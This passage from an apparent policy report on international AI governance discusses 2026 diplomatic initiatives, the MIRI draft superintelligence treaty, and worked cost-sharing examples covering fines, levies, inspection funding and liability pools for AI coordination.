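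Pax Silica is a group led by the United States that tries to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Anews reports that ten countries signed a declaration in mid-November promising to protect sensitive technology and reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. The signatories included the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and officials expected the Netherlands and Germany to follow. They agreed to form working groups on supply chains, security and the use of AI. Of all these bodies, Pax Silica comes closest to bringing together the countries whose companies lose from chip controls. That could have made it a natural place to share those losses, but its published aims concern trade among the members and do not include compensation.

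### What governments say they want

Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). IANS quotes him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make this an objection to strict rules of any kind. He also called for care with the technology's "bad elements". Frudd reports that after the summit Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

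Trump's main argument is that international rules could hold the United States back in its competition with China. This is reasonable if the rules would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, or if nobody could check what Chinese companies were doing. The argument is weaker against a limit that both countries could verify. Trump also believes that "whoever wins SI wins" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", his term for AI). Hardly any agreement would meet the participation condition of a government that really expects the winner to take everything, because no payment could make up for coming second.

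Olson's formula suggests why the two leading countries, the United States and China, might still agree to some restraint. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the damage from an AI disaster spread evenly through the world economy, it would have to reach about four times the American gain before the United States held back alone. Together the two countries produce a little over 40 per cent of world output, so as a pair they should hold back once the damage passed about two and a half times their joint gain. More than half of the damage would still fall on other countries.

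The only new limit they have described so far is modest. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It builds on a 2024 understanding that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, which probably explains why it was easy to reach. Downs and colleagues would call the agreement shallow unless it stops either army from doing something it had planned.

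Xi called at the summit for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also urged countries to keep trade and technology development open, as Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports. Openness would suit China, which wants better access to foreign technology, but it would also help the many countries that can't build their own models. Lee and Hedlin write that Chinese officials have visited AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, a sign that China may accept some restraint at home.

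Smaller powers have asked for more. On 21 September the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They want compulsory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models reach certain levels of ability. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

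Few of the signatories have a frontier developer, so most would give up little under such a system, and they would be much safer if it worked. West's neighbours around the inland sea were in the same position and had to offer West a payment. The leaders' statement mentions no payment, market access or penalty that might persuade the United States or China to join. It says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, but not who would pay to prevent that.

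On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of criminals. Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact in November 2027.

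He also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI institute. This is a real contribution because a government without its own experts could help check an agreement without paying to build an institute. The latest British budget provides another £500 million for testing AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services, though only part can go towards testing. The institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

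The plan depends on countries that Britain can't compel. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it needs both the United States and China. Britain can offer them expertise and a meeting place, but it has no equivalent of London's sealskin market to close to those who refuse. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament. Waiting avoids a British rule that might clash with a later international one, but if the talks fail in November 2027, Britain will have gone another year without either rule.

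## How could an international institution be built to carry the costs of AI coordination?

Like any agreement without a government to enforce it, Burnham's compact would have to meet two conditions. Members must be better off joining than staying out (the participation condition) and better off obeying than cheating in secret (the compliance condition). An institution that pays some of its members' costs can help with both, but it has to raise the money and avoid paying members who cheat.

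### A fine that is neither too small nor too large

Suppose that an international body sets limits for frontier developers, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. Membership is worth $480 million to one developer, because members can sell in one another's markets and their rivals face the same limits. Obeying costs it $200 million. If it joined and secretly cheated, it would save that $200 million and earn another $350 million, but would spend $100 million on hiding what it did. Inspectors catch half of all cheats, and they wrongly punish an honest developer 6 per cent of the time. All these figures are invented. With a fine of F, in millions of dollars:

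value of obeying = 480 − 200 − 0.06F

value of cheating = 480 + 350 − 100 − 0.5F

value of staying out = 0

A developer does better by obeying than by cheating if the fine is more than about $1.02 billion, and better than by staying out if the fine is less than about $4.67 billion. Above that upper limit, an honest developer would rather not join than risk being fined by mistake. With a fine of $1.46 billion, obeying is worth $192 million more to the developer than either cheating or staying out.

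Better inspection is a safer deterrent than a bigger fine because it doesn't frighten honest members. If inspectors caught only a quarter of cheats, the developer would be $173 million better off cheating.

The value of membership also depends on who else has joined. Suppose membership is worth $800 million multiplied by the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers, so that 60 per cent coverage gives the $480 million above. Joining is then worthwhile only if the agreement covers at least 36 per cent of that capacity, which a small group of cautious countries might never reach.

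Now suppose that a fund pays half of an honest member's costs, or $100 million. Obeying becomes worth $292 million more than either alternative, and the coverage needed falls to about 23 per cent. But the result depends on who pays for the grant:

| Who pays the $100 million | Gain from joining instead of staying out | Gain from obeying instead of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| There is no grant | $192 million | $192 million |
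| An outside donor | $292 million | $292 million |
| Each member, through an equal fee | $192 million | $292 million |
| Every developer, including those that stay out | $292 million | $292 million |

If members pay for their own grants, the fund works like a deposit that honest members get back. This discourages cheating but does not attract new members. Attracting them requires money from donors or from a charge that developers must pay even if they stay out.

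The table assumes that cheats never receive the grant. If cheats kept the grant unless inspectors caught them, it would add only $50 million to the gain from obeying. The fund should therefore pay only after an inspection.

This example covers one developer making one decision, and its most doubtful assumption is that cheating earns only $350 million. A company or government that secretly built a much better model might hope to get ahead of everyone else for good, whereas a factory that secretly kept using CFCs saved some money but could not use the savings to dominate its rivals. Once cheating is worth more than about $1.95 billion, no fine is both large enough to deter it and small enough for an honest member to accept. The grant raises that limit to about $2.8 billion, which is still small for an industry of this size.

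### Paying a rival with knowledge

Cash is a poor way to buy restraint from a rival that is trying to catch up. Suppose the United States offered China $10 billion a year to stop developing frontier models. After a few years, the American lead might be so large that China could no longer threaten to resume the race, and the United States could stop paying. If the United States paid everything at the start, China could take the money and keep developing the models. Both governments can foresee these problems, so they would probably not make the deal.

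Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) suggests a deal in which the country that is behind in a technology race gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because the country that is behind keeps learning, it could resume racing if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. Canada and Japan were in a similar position under the seal treaty, since they could have gone back to hunting seals at sea.

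The argument rests on a mathematical model of two competing states whose new technologies can harm both. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works in the model only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. A state that is almost level with its rival would rather try to win, while one that is far ahead has little reason to share because it has little to fear from its rival. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

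The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The help with civilian technology probably contributed, as did American promises to defend allies.

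AI is harder than nuclear technology to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A power station and a bomb are different machines, but the same AI model can help a chemist design a medicine and an engineer build a better model. Methods for keeping models secure and under control would be the safest thing to share, but even these can be difficult to hand over. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* finds that countries have a mixed record of sharing nuclear safety technology. For the more complex methods, scientists had to cooperate closely before they trusted one another enough to pass on practical know-how without giving away secrets. American and Chinese AI researchers would find it hard to cooperate that closely while their governments are tightening controls on chips.

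### Sharing AI with countries outside the race

Most countries are not in the AI race and might support an agreement in return for a share of the results. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things a leading country could share: resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished systems, and part of the profits. The leading country could require recipients to follow safety rules in return.

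Access is the easiest of these to take back. A company can close a customer's account in minutes, but it cannot recall a model people have already downloaded. Being able to withdraw access helps with enforcement, but it also lets the leading country put pressure on the recipient over unrelated matters. Dennis and colleagues recognise that danger, and also warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities and may be unnecessary if companies would have sold their products abroad anyway.

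A more basic difficulty is that many of the countries that most need help have little AI development to restrain. Kenya signed the Finnish president's call for controls, but it has no frontier developer. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and the Gulf states host large data centres, so an agreement would be much easier to enforce with their help. If the leading countries share benefits to secure cooperation, they will probably favour these richer places, much as the donors in the Gulf crisis favoured Egypt over most of the countries hurt by the embargo. Help for Kenya would need another justification, such as fairness, and funding that did not depend on what Kenya could offer in return.

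### Who pays the inspectors?

Inspection is easier to pay for because its cost is predictable and fairly small. The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, and over a third of it goes on inspections. Member states pay compulsory contributions based on their United Nations dues, with a discount for poorer countries on the part that pays for inspections. A country with no reactors helps to pay for inspecting Japan's. This is reasonable because everyone is safer if nobody diverts nuclear fuel into bombs, but it also means that a country that builds ten more plants does not pay the full cost of inspecting them.

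The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, puts more of the cost on whoever created the danger. A country that owns chemical weapons has to pay for destroying them and normally for the inspectors who watch the destruction. Members share the cost of inspecting ordinary chemical factories. Other governments have helped pay for destroying weapons when insisting that the owner pay would have delayed disarmament. The United States spent about $1 billion helping Russia destroy its stocks, and in 2014 other countries paid for much of the work of removing and destroying Syria's.

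An AI agreement could combine the two methods. The owners of data centres could pay for cameras and other monitoring equipment according to how many chips they have, while all members shared the cost of a central office and research. These payments would not cover the largest losses from inspection. A data centre loses income while inspectors interrupt its work, and its owner may lose secrets. The institution could compensate owners for the interruption, but it could not make information secret again after a rival had learned it.

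Paying for inspectors does not ensure that anyone acts on their reports. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA cannot punish a country, only report it to the UN Security Council. This would be a serious weakness in an AI institution, because the United States and China, the two countries that most need inspecting, can both veto the Council's decisions.

Some researchers have considered giving a single international project a monopoly on the most dangerous work. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, an agreement based on verification, or rules to stop the technology from spreading would be the most feasible way to govern technology with military uses. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, but countries might lose some of their sovereignty.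 It would also change who bears the costs, because governments would pay for the project and the companies it displaced would want compensation.

### What a small levy could buy

The companies' own spending is an obvious source of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise

0.001 × $725 billion = $725 million

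The levy would raise about seven times what the British, American and Canadian AI institutes together spend in a year, and more than the IAEA's regular budget. That would pay for many inspectors but cover little of what members lose by holding back. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter because of a change to the chip controls, eleven times what the levy would raise in a year.

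Shareholders in the four companies would probably bear most of the levy at first, because the companies can already charge as much as customers will pay while computing power is scarce. Later the companies might build slightly less and charge slightly more, which would shift some of the cost to AI developers that rent computing power and to people who pay for chatbots. If the companies could deduct the levy from their taxable profits, the US government would lose about $150 million a year at the current 21 per cent tax rate, so American taxpayers would be paying about a fifth of the levy.

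Hardly any of the money would come from other countries, which is a good reason for Congress to refuse. A fairer levy would also cover Chinese and European companies, but they spend much less, so American companies would still pay most of it.

The levy would also barely slow anyone down, because it adds only $1 to every $1,000 of spending. It charges a data centre that stores photographs at the same rate as one that trains a dangerous model. A charge on very large training runs would match the danger better, but somebody would first have to measure those runs. It may therefore make sense to start with the crude levy and use the revenue to pay for the inspections a better one would need.

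### Insuring against damage abroad

None of this would help a foreign hospital if an escaped model damaged its computers. It might have to sue an American company in an American court and show which of several companies caused the failure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives people false advice, they may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is not settled in law whether the American developer owes them anything.

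Tran examines how governments deal with nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and financial crises. Ideas that might carry over to AI include strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness, and compensation funds. Governments could also act as insurers of last resort. Tran does not propose a particular design, and doubts that rival countries will agree on one soon.

Suppose that ten developers formed a pool like the one for American reactors, but with a larger share for the company at fault (these figures are invented too):

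1. The developer whose model did the damage pays the first $2 billion, through insurance that it has to carry.
2. The pool pays up to $20 billion more. The same developer provides a quarter of this, and the other nine split the rest.
3. Governments pay the next $50 billion, in proportion to the AI computing power in their countries.

If an accident did $12 billion of damage, the developer responsible would pay $4.5 billion, or 37.5 per cent, and each of the other nine would pay about $830 million. The developer at fault would have a much stronger reason to be careful than a reactor owner, whose share through the American pool was about 1 per cent in the earlier example. The ten developers would want to inspect one another's work, but unlike the power companies, they compete for the same customers.

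Insurers would also struggle to set a price. Tran reports that some large insurers have begun to offer cover for losses from chatbots' mistakes, where the victim is easy to identify and the damage easy to count. Insurers have no comparable record of models escaping and attacking power grids.

The worst accidents could exceed any compensation pool. Suppose that a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The average damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so it bears an average of $500 million, or 5 per cent, and outsiders bear the rest. Governments could charge it in advance for the other 95 per cent, but nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to set the fee. After the *Prestige* oil spill, the Spanish state could pay much of what the funds did not. No state could do that for a loss of $10 trillion,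 and if an accident killed everyone, there would be nobody left to compensate. Liability is therefore useful for moderate accidents, but the largest ones need rules to prevent them.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has proposed such a rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt work on AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, possibly for decades.

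The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ basic calculations and requires approval for those above 10²². Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s in one place would have to keep the chips in a facility open to inspectors.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of an executive council, and would have to agree on every important decision. The council would pay the treaty's regular budget, so the two governments with the most power would bear the cost of running it. But they could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only make recommendations.

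Chip owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Governments might also buy chips from them or subsidise their electricity. Scher and colleagues admit that under the treaty people would also give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Someone who puts that risk much lower might ask who would compensate countries for the delay in useful AI, for example if their hospitals had to wait twenty years for a better model.

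Under the draft, countries that stayed out would not get AI chips. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. The draft also allows military force as a last resort. Countries would therefore lose a great deal by refusing to join or by leaving, which is the condition best supported by the earlier cases. The United States and China together could probably control the supply of chips, as London once controlled the market for sealskins.

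The penalty becomes strong only after both the United States and China have joined. Other countries can hardly deny chips to the United States, where Nvidia is based, and China is building its own. The penalty would work best against countries that were never likely to build superintelligence, and it would force them to accept limits without compensating them for what they lose.

Technical progress would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing power when the treaty began. The draft treaty therefore also bans some research, and lets the head of its technical body make immediate changes to the limits that last for 30 days. An AI limit might be out of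 date within months, whereas governments could leave the limits on oil-spill compensation unchanged for years.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign this treaty now. They describe a possible route that begins with joint declarations and the tracking of chips, followed by confidential reports and notice of large training runs. The two countries would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them before the full treaty took effect. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. This order spreads the costs over time, but it lets a government stop after the early, low-cost stages.

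### Preparing before anyone agrees to stop

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would start with measures that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks of AI never arrive. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They also want measures that avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.

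Among other things, they recommend more openness about how companies automate AI research, and faster work on technology for checking agreements between countries that distrust each other. If slowing down became necessary, they would set danger thresholds and give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into wider use of existing models. That would cost companies less than a complete halt, and a government can prepare for it without a foreign partner.

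But cheap preparation does not bind anybody. A government could pay for excellent monitoring equipment and still refuse to let inspectors in. Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain influence in negotiations. This could backfire if Stafford and Trager are right that a country with a very long lead has less reason to bargain.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will do much before something goes badly wrong. Their report for the British research institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argues that a crisis could make coordination possible, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety, but warns that crises have not reliably produced good rules. It recommends drafting treaties in advance and giving AI institutes funded powers to respond to emergencies.

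A crisis would make it easier to agree on inspections, but it might make it harder to agree on payment, because governments would know who had caused the damage and who had suffered it. The draft treaty should therefore already specify who pays.

### A path in three stages

These proposals suggest an order in which governments could act. They would start by paying for reports of incidents, then share the cost of inspections, and finally agree on transfers to countries that give something up and on liability to outsiders. The table tests each stage against the conditions that earlier institutions seemed to need:

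| Condition | Paid incident reports | Shared inspections | Transfers and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers would suffer much of the harm | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Money without fresh goodwill | Needs only a small fee | Needs compulsory dues or a levy | Needs a much larger levy |
| Payment rule fixed before the loss | Yes | Yes | Only if governments agree early |
| Loss easy to measure | No | Mostly | For small accidents |
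| Costly to refuse or leave | Slightly | Only if members control chips | Only if members control chips |
| Losers have a voice | Members only | Members only | Outsiders would need a right to claim |
| Monitoring | Weak | Yes | Yes, if inspections work |

Paying cash for incident reports would be expensive. In the earlier example, reporting an accident cost a country $300 million, while staying silent about one that never left the developer's network had an expected cost of only $50 million. The institution would have to pay more than $250 million to make reporting such an accident worthwhile for the country, so the whole $725 million levy would buy only two of these reports a year. Countries might also exaggerate minor incidents to get the money.

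Lowering the cost of reporting an accident would be better. A neutral group of experts could receive each report in confidence, remove the country's name and any sensitive details, and pass on only the lesson. If that cut the cost to $60 million, a payment of just over $10 million would be enough. The group could also share its lessons only with members that report their own accidents, though it would be hard to know which members were not reporting them.

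Reports can also create risk if they reveal how capable a rival's models are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that two countries may take fewer risks if they learn they are far apart in capability, but more if they learn they are close. The experts should therefore explain how a safeguard failed without revealing how capable the model was.

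*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a useful addition to this stage. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in particular emergencies. They could back the plans with bonds or insurance, and would lose the money if they did not act as promised in an emergency. These penalties would be in place before anyone agreed to a general limit on AI. But companies dislike giving up their freedom to decide later, so governments would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to public computing power.

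Shared inspections would have to follow quickly. Scher and colleagues expect that chips that can be securely monitored remotely are two to five years away, so inspectors would have to visit data centres until then. Governments can start paying for the technology now, since it would be useful for almost any agreement. But they should not wait for perfect equipment if, as Anthropic's data suggest, models are improving faster each year.

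Transfers and liability come last in this sequence because they cost the most, but governments should agree on the liability formula during the first stage, before anyone knows whose model will cause the first disaster. There is less uncertainty about who will pay than there was for oil spills, though, because most frontier models are American and the United States can expect to pay more often than it receives.

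The United States would need a reason to agree, and a limit on liability might provide one. American developers would agree to pay foreign victims automatically, and in return other countries would limit the developers' liability. The cap on nuclear reactor owners' liability is a similar bargain. A lower limit would be easier for Washington to accept, but victims of a large accident would bear more of the losses themselves.
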